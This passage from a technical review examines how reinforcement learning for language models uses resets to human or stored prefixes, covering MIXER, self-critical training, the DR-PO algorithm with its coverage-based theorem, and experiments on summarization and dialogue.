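where the sum runs only over endings of the same opening and $b$ is a baseline. If the discriminator gives two endings a 1% and a 2% chance of being real, their weights before the baseline are about one third and two thirds. Both endings are bad, but the generator still learns which is less bad. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt in a similar spirit.

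$N$ then falls towards zero. For English sentences of up to 35 words, it started at 30 and fell by five at a time. As in MIXER, a likelihood term also trains the generator on the clamped words. Che and colleagues argue that a real opening leaves only a few sensible endings, which makes the distribution simpler to learn. Every real sentence in the batch also gets its own group of endings, so the generator can't leave out whole kinds of sentence, a common failure in GANs.

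MaliGAN achieved most of its improvement on the English sentences without prefixes. Teacher forcing reached a test perplexity of 138.2 (lower is better), MaliGAN without prefixes 125.3, and the full version 123.8, so the prefixes could account for at most 1.5 of the 14.4 points. The prefixes may have mattered more on Chinese poems with seven characters to a line, where BLEU rose from 0.319 to 0.489 without them and to 0.553 with them. The full version also changes how it groups samples for comparison, so these differences do not isolate the effect of the human text. MaliGAN also lacks the fixed reward that PSDP assumes, because the discriminator keeps learning while the prefix shrinks.

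*Language Generation with Recurrent Generative Adversarial Networks without Pre-training* (Press, Bar and colleagues, 2017) reports a small experiment that separates the use of human text as context from the curriculum. Its character-level generator has no pretraining. In "teacher helping", the generator receives a stretch of real text and adds one character, and the discriminator judges the result. The real text serves only as context, because no loss trains the generator to imitate it. The curriculum, which uses no human text, has the generator write sequences of one character, then two, and so on up to 32.

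Press and colleagues measured how many of the word pairs in the generated text also occurred in a held-out human text. All four of these versions trained on sequences of varying length:

| | Without human context | With human context |
|---|---|---|
| Without curriculum | 8.6% | 44.6% |
| With curriculum | 24.5% | 54.1% |

Both helped, and the human context helped more. The samples were still poor ("Republicans friends like come ti"), and Press and colleagues warned that training a model only to continue real text may leave exposure bias. Their curriculum lengthens the text from the front, while MIXER's works backwards from the end, so we can't tell from the table how much MIXER's schedule contributed.

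### What happened to the shrinking prefix

MIXER's schedule spread quickly at first. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) used it to train a chatbot. They applied the likelihood loss to the first $L$ tokens of a reply and reinforcement learning to the rest, and gradually lowered $L$ to zero. The reward favoured replies that fitted the preceding conversation, to discourage stock answers such as "I don't know". They then applied the same idea to whole simulated conversations, lengthening them from two turns to at most five.

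*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that MIXER was very sensitive to the form of its schedule and to other settings. The paper's alternative estimates the value of each word by completing the sentence several times from that point, which made training faster and more stable.

The strongest evidence against the schedule came from Rennie and colleagues, who had at first used it themselves. Their method, self-critical sequence training, is REINFORCE with an unusual baseline, the score of the caption the model writes when it always picks the most probable word. A sampled caption gains probability only if it scores higher than that caption. With MIXER's schedule, the CIDEr score rose from 90.9 after pretraining to 104.9 with MIXER and 106.3 with the self-critical baseline.

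They then turned the schedule off. Training became faster, and the results were equal or better with both their baseline and MIXER's learned one. A stronger captioning network scored 97.9 after pretraining and then went straight to reinforcement learning on whole captions. It averaged 110.4 with plain REINFORCE, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the self-critical one. Once the model had a decent start, human prefixes gave no measurable benefit, while a better baseline added a few points.

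This result is expected if resets help only attempts that would otherwise fail. MSCOCO captions are short, CIDEr gives partial credit, and a pretrained captioner already writes captions that earn some of it. MIXER was designed around the problem that learning from a random start is hopeless, and pretraining alone removes that problem. However, the experiment covers only one captioning dataset and gives little evidence about tasks on which a pretrained model earns no reward.

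Imitation outlived the prefix. Shi (2018), in *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, describes a successor for summarization that adds the two losses over the entire text:

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{SFT}}$$

The human summary is still a target here, but the model no longer continues from part of it during reinforcement learning. This made summaries more readable while keeping ROUGE higher than with teacher forcing alone. In captioning, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on complete captions became the standard method, and *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still follows it. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) replaces the self-critical step with GRPO and also uses no prefix schedule.

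In 2023, Chang and colleagues returned to using prefixes that the policy had not written itself. They started PPO rollouts from partial texts written by a guide model and used those texts only as context.

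## How does dataset reset policy optimization work, and what does it guarantee?

The guide model in that 2023 method had to write its partial texts during training. Dataset reset policy optimization (DR-PO), a preference training method that Chang and colleagues introduced a year later, takes them from stored responses instead. Ordinary preference training stops using its stored data once the reward model is ready, whereas DR-PO keeps drawing starting points from stored text. Chang and colleagues proved that DR-PO can match any policy that this text covers, although that condition is more demanding for language models than it looks.

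### The algorithm step by step

DR-PO starts with an SFT model, $M$ pairs of responses with human preference labels, and a set of unlabelled responses to reset to. The unlabelled set can be much larger, because nobody has to judge it.

1. Fit the reward model to the labelled pairs by choosing the reward function that makes the recorded human choices most probable. The reward model then stays fixed.
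2. Make a copy of the SFT model. This is the first policy, $\pi^1$.
3. Draw a stored response at random, and a random position in it. The prompt and the tokens before that position form the starting state.
4. Let the current policy $\pi^t$ write from there to the end.
5. For each new token, record the reward and the logarithm of $\pi^t(a \mid s)/\pi^{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)$. Averaged over many samples, this logarithm estimates the KL divergence from the SFT model.
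6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the batch contains $N$ rollouts, update the policy on the batch, and go back to step 3. Stop after $T$ rounds.

Standard PPO differs only in step 3, where it starts from the prompt. Step 6 can use any policy gradient method. Chang and colleagues used PPO in their experiments, with the KL penalty subtracted from the reward, and found that settings that worked for ordinary PPO also worked with resets. Their theorem applies to a different update, natural policy gradient.

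### The natural policy gradient update

This update first trains a critic, a function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the final reward if the policy writes token $a$ in state $s$ and then completes the response. The critic learns by least squares to predict each rollout's total reward from only the starting state and the first new token.

The policy step then chooses new token probabilities $p$ for every state, maximizing

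$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(s,a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \pi^t(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the price of moving away from the SFT model, and the step size $\eta$ controls how far the policy can move in one round. The solution has a closed form:

$$\pi^{t+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi^{\text{SFT}}(a \mid s)^{\frac{\eta\lambda}{\eta\lambda+1}}\; \pi^{t}(a \mid s)^{\frac{1}{\eta\lambda+1}}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta}{\eta\lambda+1}\,Q(s,a)\right)$$

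The new policy is a weighted geometric average of the SFT model and the old policy, shifted towards tokens with high estimated reward. Suppose the SFT model gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, and the critic estimates a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, with $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. One update from the SFT model raises A's probability to 69%. If the critic's estimates stay the same, repeated updates bring it to about 98%.

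Token C's probability stays at zero, however high the critic's estimate for it, because the formula multiplies by its SFT probability. The policy therefore stays within the support of the SFT model, the set of tokens to which that model gives nonzero probability. A real language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the support alone excludes nothing, and the size of $\lambda$ matters more. Applying the formula repeatedly from $\pi^1 = \pi^{\text{SFT}}$ shows that a token's probability can grow by at most a factor of $e^{r_{\max}/\lambda}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. In this example the limit is about 55.

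### The theorem

Theorem 5.7 in the paper by Chang and colleagues compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with a good policy $\pi^*$, which need not be the best one possible. It assumes that the true reward is among the candidate reward functions $\mathcal{R}$, and that the candidate critics $\mathcal{F}$ include the correct one for every round. It also assumes that three coverage constants are finite:

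- $C_{\text{TR}}$ is the largest ratio, over all complete responses, between the probability that $\pi^*$ writes the response and the probability that the SFT model does.
- $C_{\text{ST}}$ is the same ratio for reaching a state and then choosing a particular next token.
- $C_{\text{SFT}}(B)$ is the largest whole-response ratio for any policy whose KL divergence from the SFT model is at most $B$ in every state.

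Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \Big(\sqrt{C_{\text{TR}}} + \sqrt{C_{\text{SFT}}(Tr_{\max}/\lambda)}\Big)\,\epsilon_{\text{MLE}} \;+\; 2H\sqrt{C_{\text{ST}}}\;\epsilon_{\text{eval}} \;+\; \frac{2H^{3/2}r_{\max}\log C_{\text{ST}}}{\sqrt{T}} \;+\; \lambda H\log C_{\text{ST}}$$

where $J$ is the expected true reward and, up to constants,

$$\epsilon_{\text{MLE}} = \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{M}}, \qquad \epsilon_{\text{eval}} = r_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

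The terms with $\epsilon_{\text{MLE}}$ come from errors in the reward model. The theorem assumes that the labelled pairs are SFT responses, so with enough pairs the reward model becomes accurate on SFT responses. The coverage constants limit how much larger its error can be on responses from $\pi^*$ and from the trained policy.

The factor $\kappa$ reflects the fact that when people choose one response over another almost every time, their choices hardly show how much better it is. In the Bradley–Terry model, $\kappa = 2 + e^{r_{\max}} + e^{-r_{\max}}$, which is about 5 for a reward range of 1 and 150 for a range of 5. The number of comparisons needed grows with $\kappa^2$. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) describes this exponential dependence on the reward range as a property of the Bradley–Terry model itself that better analysis would not remove.

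The term with $\epsilon_{\text{eval}}$ comes from errors in the critic and shrinks with more rollouts. The remaining two terms are optimization error. One shrinks with more rounds of training, and the other arises because the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the SFT model even when the SFT model is worse.

A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the pull towards the SFT model, but it also lets the policy move further from the text on which the reward model is reliable, so $C_{\text{SFT}}$ grows. Increasing the number of rounds $T$ has the same disadvantage in the theorem, which bounds the policy's KL divergence by $Tr_{\max}/\lambda$.

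Corollary 5.8 turns the theorem into sample sizes. To get within $\varepsilon$ of $\pi^*$, it sets $\lambda = \varepsilon/(3H\log C_{\text{ST}})$ and requires

$$T = \frac{36H^3r_{\max}^2\log^2 C_{\text{ST}}}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N \gtrsim \frac{H^2r_{\max}^2\,C_{\text{ST}}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

$$M \gtrsim \frac{\kappa^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(C_{\text{TR}} + C_{\text{SFT}}\!\left(\frac{108H^4r_{\max}^3\log^3 C_{\text{ST}}}{\varepsilon^3}\right)\right)$$

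leaving out constants and logarithms in $N$ and $M$. Chang and colleagues conclude that the number of labelled pairs and the number of unlabelled responses both grow roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

This is too optimistic for the unlabelled responses. The detailed algorithm in the appendix divides $N$ stored responses equally among the $T$ rounds, so each round has only $N/T$. As a result, the appendix's error bound contains a factor of $T$ that is missing from the main theorem. The theorem is right if $N$ counts the rollouts in each round, as in the step-by-step version above. The total is then $TN$, which grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. This is still polynomial, but halving the permitted error takes 16 times as many rollouts instead of four.

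### Where the proof uses the resets

The proof relies on an identity called the performance difference lemma:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^t) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h \sim \pi^*}\left[\sum_a \big(\pi^*(a \mid s_h) - \pi^t(a \mid s_h)\big)\,Q^{\pi^t}(s_h, a)\right]$$

At each state that $\pi^*$ visits, the sum in brackets measures how much better the next token from $\pi^*$ is than the current policy's, if the current policy generates the rest. So the critic has to be accurate at the states that $\pi^*$ visits. When every rollout starts from the prompt, the critic is trained only on states that the current policy reaches, and that policy may no longer generate the openings that $\pi^*$ uses. Resets keep those openings in the critic's training data in every round.

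The version of DR-PO in the proof also draws the first new token from the SFT model half the time. Otherwise the critic would learn little about tokens that $\pi^*$ uses but the current policy almost never samples.

With an accurate critic, a policy that is much worse than $\pi^*$ moves closer to it in KL divergence at the next update. The divergence is finite initially, so this can't go on forever, and the average shortfall over the $T$ rounds has to become small. Because the bound is on this average, the guarantee is for a policy picked at random from all $T$ rounds. The proof then adds the error from training on an estimated reward.

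All the stored responses in the theorem are samples from the SFT model. In the first round the policy is the SFT model, so its own rollouts from the prompt would visit the same states as the stored responses, equally often. Resets help only once the policy has drifted, by preserving access to openings that the SFT model writes, and they add no openings that it would not find. If the SFT model pressed the buttons of the 20-position lock at random, only one stored sequence in 524,288 would begin with the right 19 presses. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the exponential saving from the earlier lock example, where someone else provided the correct presses.

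### Coverage over 53 tokens

In many control problems, $C_{\text{ST}}$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{TR}}$. For example, a machine might have two buttons and a state that is the number of presses so far. The SFT policy presses either button with equal probability, and the good policy always presses the left one. At every step, the good policy is twice as likely to be in a given state and press left, so $C_{\text{ST}} = 2$. But it is $2^{53}$ times as likely to produce 53 left presses in a row, so $C_{\text{TR}}$ is about $9 \times 10^{15}$. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that the gap can be exponential, and that learning from comparisons of whole trajectories cannot in general avoid the larger constant. Later results, including those of Jia and colleagues and *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*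 (2026), show that the smaller constant is enough under other assumptions.

For text there is no smaller constant to use. As *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) explains, a robot arm can reach the same joint positions by many different movements, but a text prefix contains its own history, so there is only one way to reach it. At the last step, the state is the prompt and all the tokens but one, and adding the next token gives the entire response. Covering states and tokens therefore means covering whole responses, and

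$$C_{\text{ST}} = C_{\text{TR}} = \max_y \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Jia and colleagues make the same observation about token-level language models.

A product of 53 ratios can be large even when each ratio is close to 1. If the good policy doubles the SFT model's probability at every token of some response, the constant is $2^{53}$, and if it raises each probability by only 10%, the constant is still $1.1^{53}$, or about 156.

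The summarization experiments by Chang and colleagues give some idea of which case is realistic. Their DR-PO policy ended with an average KL divergence of 16.84 from the SFT model. The largest ratio cannot be below the one implied by the average logarithm, so for some response it is at least $e^{16.84}$, or about 20 million. Spread over 53 tokens, this is a factor of 1.37 per token. The table shows what the corollary requires for a good policy at each of these distances, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $r_{\max} = 1$:

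| Factor per token | Coverage constant | Rollouts per round, $N$ | Rounds, $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 156 | $4 \times 10^{7}$ | $1 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 1.37 | $2 \times 10^{7}$ | $6 \times 10^{12}$ | $2 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 2 | $9 \times 10^{15}$ | $3 \times 10^{21}$ | $7 \times 10^{11}$ |

For comparison, the training set has 117,000 posts with reference summaries, and one pass over it in batches of 512 takes about 230 rounds. Worst-case bounds usually far exceed what training requires in practice, so how they grow matters more than their absolute values. The number of rounds depends only on the logarithm of the coverage constant and stays within two orders of magnitude. The number of rollouts is proportional to the constant itself, and so is the part of $M$ that depends on $C_{\text{TR}}$. The bounds are polynomial in $C_{\text{ST}}$ and $H$, but for text $C_{\text{ST}}$ can be exponential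 in $H$.

The constant $C_{\text{SFT}}$ is worse. In the mildest case in the table, the corollary evaluates it at a KL divergence of about $10^{14}$ per token. This limit is loose enough to allow every policy, including one that always writes the response that is least likely under the SFT model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the SFT model gives that response a probability of at most $1/50{,}000^{53}$, so $C_{\text{SFT}}$ is at least $10^{249}$, and the corollary requires more than $10^{249}$ labelled comparisons. Chang and colleagues correctly note that $C_{\text{SFT}}$ is finite for any finite KL divergence, but it is too large to be useful for text of this length.

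The paper's appendix avoids these probability ratios by using constants that measure how much larger the errors of the reward model and the critic can be on other policies' text than on SFT text. Suppose every candidate reward is a weight times a single quality score between 0 and 1, and the scores of two random SFT responses typically differ by 0.2. A wrong weight then causes errors in comparisons between SFT responses, and its error on any other pair is at most five times as large. A constant of 5 therefore replaces $\sqrt{C_{\text{TR}}}$ and $\sqrt{C_{\text{SFT}}}$, whatever the length of the text. A neural reward model is much more flexible than a single weight, and nobody has a comparable bound for one. In this form, the guarantee depends on how well the reward model and the critic generalize, which has to be measured by experiment.

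### Can any algorithm avoid the exponential?

Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the earlier tree with a reward at a single leaf to show an exponential lower bound. If the SFT model chooses branches at random, the coverage constant in this tree is exponential, and DR-PO's bound must be too, or it would contradict the lower bound.

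Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a similar limit for language models. It applies to algorithms that sample complete responses from the starting model or from any other model in the class being trained. In the worst case, the number of samples these algorithms need is, up to constants, at least the smaller of the coverage constant and $e^{r_{\max}/\lambda}$. The second quantity appears because the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting model's probability for a response by at most that factor, regardless of length. With a reward range $r_{\max}$ of 1 and a KL coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.05, the factor is about 485 million. A fixed KL penalty therefore limits how large this lower bound can get, but it also makes the target policy closer to the SFT model.

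Choosing which prefixes to sample from can reduce computation further. Foster and colleagues also designed an algorithm that works from the last token to the first, like PSDP, and samples next tokens from prefixes it chooses. Its running time depends on the largest ratio at any single token instead of the product of the ratios over all tokens. In the doubling example, the largest ratio is 2 and the product is $9 \times 10^{15}$. The result assumes a simplified model in which only the last layer is trainable and can represent the best policy exactly. They call the result a proof of concept.

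Another way to avoid the constant is to reset to the good policy's own states. Setlur and colleagues adapted DR-PO's proof to verifiable rewards and prefixes from correct solutions. They assume that the policy class contains some policy $\mu$ that writes exactly the stored solutions. With $\pi^0$ as the starting model, their bound is, up to a constant factor,

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi^0)/T} \;+\; \sqrt{\log(T|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)/N}$$

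The guarantee no longer includes the reward model's error, because an automatic check provides the reward. It also drops the coverage constant, because the critic trains on the states where the performance difference lemma requires accuracy. Only a KL divergence remains, which is a logarithm. If the starting model gives each of the 53 tokens in a stored solution a probability of 50%, the divergence is $53 \log 2$, or about 37.

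Setlur and colleagues also show that this algorithm can solve a worst-case problem on which the same method without prefixes gets almost no reward until its number of samples approaches $e^H$. As with PSDP, though, the bound leaves out the work of finding the good states. If the starting model writes a particular 53-token solution with probability $2^{-53}$ and no other solution is correct, finding it by sampling takes about $9 \times 10^{15}$ attempts on average. Leaving this work out can be reasonable for problems that people have already solved.

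### How the experiments differ from the theorem

The most important difference is the source of the prefixes. The theorem assumes that they are sampled from the SFT model, while in the summarization experiments Chang and colleagues take them from summaries written by people. The SFT model was trained on the same summaries but imitates them imperfectly, so human prefixes can take the policy to good states that the SFT model would rarely reach. This is closer to the situation in the theorem by Setlur and colleagues, and it could make resets more useful than DR-PO's own theorem suggests. Human prefixes could also put the policy in states that it will never reach by itself. DR-PO's theorem doesn't cover either possibility.

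The reward model's training data also differs between the theorem and the experiments. In the theorem, the training pairs come from the SFT model. The experiments used a preference dataset from 2020, whose summaries cannot have come from the SFT model because Chang and colleagues trained it later. The coverage constants therefore don't describe how far the reward model has to generalize in the experiments.

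The experiments also replace natural policy gradient with PPO, which Chang and colleagues describe as a heuristic approximation to it. PPO takes a few clipped gradient steps on a network that shares its weights across all states, so the closed-form update and its limit on each token's probability no longer hold exactly. The experiments always draw the first new token from the current policy, instead of drawing it from the SFT model half the time. They also return the last policy, while the theorem covers one picked at random from all rounds.

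The code in the appendix also differs from the proof in its shortest prefix. The proof draws the cut point uniformly from all $H$ positions, so one attempt in 53 starts from the bare prompt. In the code, as in the earlier worked example, the shortest prefix is one token. Every attempt in the main experiments uses a reset, so the policy always receives at least one human token, unless the whole reference is a single token. With a 30-token reference, the policy never writes the first token itself. It writes the second in 3% of attempts, the 16th in 52%, and the 30th in all of them.

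This violates the condition that the bare prompt be one of the starting points. The first token of a summary can change only indirectly, through the shared weights. Setting the reset proportion below 100% would fix this, since the remaining attempts would start from the prompt.

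## What did the experiments on preference training find?

Chang and colleagues tested resets in preference training twice. In 2023, the prefixes came from a guide model and made almost no difference. In 2024, the prefixes came from people, and the trained model's summaries clearly improved. Both tests used small models and short texts, and as of late 2026 no one appears to have independently replicated the second.

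### Openings from a guide model

The 2023 method, PPO++, is PPO with a second source of starting states. In a fixed share of attempts, the guide model writes a response, the code picks a random point in it, and the policy writes the rest. The other attempts start from the prompt. The guide was the SFT model with nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least probable tokens at each step. PPO also starts from the SFT model, so neither method had extra information. This setup is close to the setting of DR-PO's theorem, where the prefixes are also SFT text.

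Chang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. On IMDB, GPT-2 continued film reviews for up to 48 tokens, and a classifier rewarded positive sentiment. On CommonGen, T5-base wrote a sentence of up to 20 tokens that had to include three to five given words, and the reward combined two automatic caption scores, CIDEr-D and SPICE. On TL;DR, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarized Reddit posts, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the summaries. The guide supplied openings in 20% of attempts on the first two tasks and 60% on the third.

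| Task | Measure | SFT | PPO | PPO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CommonGen | CIDEr-D | 14.32 | 16.91 | 16.94 |
| CommonGen | SPICE | 31.73 | 32.61 | 32.75 |
| TL;DR | Reward model score | 5.68 | 6.01 | 6.11 |
| TL;DR | Win rate | 44.3% | 54.3% | 55.0% |

PPO had almost reached the maximum score on IMDB, so resets could improve it only slightly. On CommonGen, the gain in CIDEr-D was about a tenth of the variation between the three random seeds. The win rate on TL;DR is the share of posts for which the language model Llama2-13B-chat, acting as judge, preferred the model's summary to the human reference. With 6,550 test posts, a difference of less than one percentage point could easily be due to chance, and each method had only one training run.

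The gap between PPO++ and PPO was wider when each model wrote eight summaries per post and the reward model picked the best one. In that setting, PPO++ won 60.3% of comparisons and PPO won 57.5%. Chance in the judging is unlikely to explain the difference, but random variation between training runs could.

If resets make search easier, they should help most on hard prompts. Chang and colleagues compared three-word CommonGen prompts with longer, harder ones, but they reported the result for PPO++ inconsistently. They wrote in the text that it did almost as well on the harder prompts as on the short ones, but in the figure caption that it didn't.

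AggreVaTeD uses the reverse arrangement, in which the policy writes the opening and the guide finishes it. This rewards the policy for openings that suit the guide, so the guide's ability limits what the policy can learn. Its win rate on TL;DR was 49.0%, well below PPO's.

### Openings written by people

The main DR-PO experiment also used TL;DR, but with a 2.8-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family. Chang and colleagues trained it for one pass over the human summaries, then continued with either PPO or DR-PO under the same settings. Both methods trained low-rank adapters, which are matrices added to the model to change its behaviour while its original weights stay fixed.

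A third method in the comparison, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, making the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. It therefore needs no rollouts or separate reward model.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the human references on 600 test posts. The figures are averages over three seeds:

| Method | Win rate | Reward model score | KL from SFT model | ROUGE-L |
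|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.6 ± 0.2% | −0.51 ± 0.04 | – | 24.87 |
| DPO | 52.6 ± 0.4% | – | 37.33 ± 2.01 | 22.05 |
| PPO | 62.3 ± 2.5% | 1.17 ± 0.13 | 16.32 ± 1.46 | 24.97 |
| DR-PO | 70.2 ± 1.7% | 1.52 ± 0.09 | 16.84 ± 0.83 | 25.12 |

DR-PO's 7.9-point lead over PPO is large compared with the variation between seeds. DR-PO also does better than PPO under the reward model, as it does in GPT-4's evaluation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward advantage of 0.35 means that people should prefer the DR-PO summary about 59% of the time.

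DR-PO got this reward with a KL divergence from the SFT model only slightly higher than PPO's. When Chang and colleagues grouped the test summaries by KL divergence, DR-PO scored higher than PPO in most groups. ROUGE-L hardly changed, so the summaries did not become noticeably more similar to the human references that supplied the openings.

DR-PO and PPO summaries were each compared with the human reference and never with each other, so a 70% win rate for DR-PO does not mean it beat PPO 70% of the time. The reference can be easy to beat. In one example from the paper, the post is about someone in a long relationship who has fallen in love with a friend, and the human summary is four clipped phrases. GPT-4 preferred the DR-PO summary for its detail and called the human one "too abbreviated". The win rates are not adjusted for length, so some of the improvement could come from longer summaries.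 Two other DR-PO summaries in the paper nearly copy the post's title.

The reward model also predicted human preferences only roughly. It matched the human label on 66% of the TL;DR comparisons, where random guessing would match 50%. GPT-4's judgments are useful because the policy was not trained on them, but the experiment includes no new human ratings.

### How many attempts should start from a prefix?

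Chang and colleagues also varied the share of rollouts that start from a human prefix, which was 100% in the main experiment. They did one run for each setting:

| Share of rollouts with a reset | Win rate | Reward model score | KL from SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (PPO) | 60.7% | 1.14 | 15.08 |
| 25% | 61.7% | 1.28 | 14.77 |
| 50% | 66.5% | 1.28 | 15.63 |
| 75% | 64.3% | 1.25 | 14.32 |
| 100% | 68.5% | 1.47 | 16.65 |

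Each win rate is based on 600 comparisons, so its standard error is about two points, not counting variation between training runs. The one-point gain at 25% and the dip at 75% are therefore too small to interpret. The overall trend is upwards, and all four runs with resets had a higher reward than PPO.

The best result came from never starting an attempt from the bare prompt, a setting that theory would advise against. GPT-4 judged summaries that the model had written from the first token, so practice at finishing human summaries improved whole summaries in this experiment. The lack of practice at beginning summaries did little harm, perhaps because the SFT model could already begin one.

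### News articles and dialogue

A model that trains on human-written openings from Reddit might learn habits that only suit Reddit. To check this, Chang and colleagues used the models trained on TL;DR to summarize CNN and Daily Mail news articles without further training. DR-PO won 12.0% of comparisons with the reference summaries, PPO won 8.5%, and DPO won 6.0%. An SFT model trained on the news articles won 10.5%.

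All four models lost about nine times out of ten, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so the win rates are weak evidence of an advantage. The ROUGE scores differ more, with DR-PO scoring 29.53 on ROUGE-1, compared with 23.62 for PPO and 25.60 for the model trained on news. There is at least no sign that resets made the model worse at summarizing unfamiliar text.

The last experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), in which the model writes the next reply in a conversation. Chang and colleagues trained Pythia models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, using three seeds for each. DR-PO had the highest GPT-4 win rate at every size. From 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, PPO and DR-PO improved by similar amounts, and both improved more than SFT and DPO.

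### The quantity that nobody measured

The theory of resets is about how many attempts a learner needs to reach a given reward, but these experiments measured the reward after a fixed amount of training. DR-PO may have passed PPO's final score of 1.17 after a tenth of its training or only near the end. A plot of reward against the number of rollouts would show which, but neither paper includes one. The 2023 paper plots the rewards of checkpoints from iterations 20 to 100 only against perplexity and KL divergence.

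Longer training did not seem to bring PPO closer to DR-PO's score of 1.52. PPO scored 1.17 in the main experiment, whose listed settings specify one pass over the posts, and 1.14 in the ablation, which used two. However, these were separate runs, and the learning rate in each fell to zero by the end, so the two scores are not points on a single learning curve.

DR-PO also generated less text per attempt, because a random cut in a 30-token reference supplies 15 tokens on average. With the same number of rollouts, it therefore trained on fewer tokens of its own and still reached a higher reward. The reduction is a modest constant factor, and it doesn't show how the amount of training needed grows with length.

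The main weakness of these experiments as a test of the theory is that the summaries have at most 53 tokens and no experiment varies their length, although the exponential savings should appear as texts get longer. The models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, were modest in size even for 2024, and the TL;DR runs trained adapters instead of all the weights. The results do not show how a much stronger model would respond to the same human openings.

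The 2024 experiments also lack a control, a PPO run that keeps imitating the human summaries during reinforcement learning. Such a run would have shown whether the summaries are more useful as starting points than as examples to copy. In the 2023 experiments, both PPO and PPO++ had an extra loss term for this imitation, but the 2024 settings list no such term.

### Later tests and uses

Work on preference training since 2024 has made little use of dataset resets. Some papers use similar terms for different methods, such as the "reference resets" in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which replace the reference model in the KL penalty but do not change the starting text. Others, such as *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026), use prefixes of stored text, but for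 reasoning problems with a checkable answer.

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in the same month as DR-PO and shares several of its authors, proposed a different way to improve on PPO. It samples two complete responses to a prompt and trains the policy to predict the difference between their rewards. REBEL starts every response at the prompt and uses any stored text as one of the two complete responses instead of as an opening. It also beat PPO and DPO on TL;DR, so resets are not the only way to outperform PPO on this task. The two methods could in principle be combined.

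*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), by an overlapping group of researchers, is the closest later test of stored prefixes. It extended REBEL to conversations of up to five turns, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. One version picks a random turn in a stored conversation, has the current policy continue from there twice, and trains on the difference in reward. The other, REFUEL, does the same with a conversation the current policy has conducted. Both use the same loss, so comparing them shows the effect of where the history comes from.

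GPT-4 compared the resulting conversations with those of the original model on 500 test prompts:

| Test | Stored history | Own history (REFUEL) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraInteract, simulated user, average of five turns | 54.2% | 56.6% |
| HH, questions fixed in advance | 78.6% | 82.8% |
| UltraInteract, questions fixed in advance | 34.4% | 79.6% |

The model's own histories gave better results in all three tests. With a simulated user, the stored histories did better at the first turn (58.3% to 55.2%) but worse at the fifth (54.6% to 58.6%). Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, because the policy trains on conversations that another model conducted but then has to continue its own.

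The first two differences are small for a sample of 500 prompts. The third is very large, but stored histories cannot fully explain it, because a version that also used them but trained only on the final turn won 70.4% of comparisons in the same test.

This result does not contradict DR-PO's. The replies in a stored conversation come from another model and may be no better than the policy's own, while a TL;DR prefix comes from a summary written by a person. A conversation also includes a user who reacts to each reply. Most importantly, both versions use resets, so the experiment shows which history is better to start from, but not whether starting partway helps.

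*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses stored prefixes in safety training for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Its method, RECAP, starts half of the safety-related attempts from another model's flawed reasoning, which is unsafe for harmful requests and over-cautious for harmless ones. The update excludes the prefix tokens, and the reward depends only on the final response, so the model has to correct the flawed reasoning to score well.

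RECAP made an 8-billion-parameter model safer even when the model responded without a supplied prefix. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts that disguise harmful requests, 88.8% of its responses were safe, compared with 72.9% after the same training without prefixes. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the technique for half of its training data.

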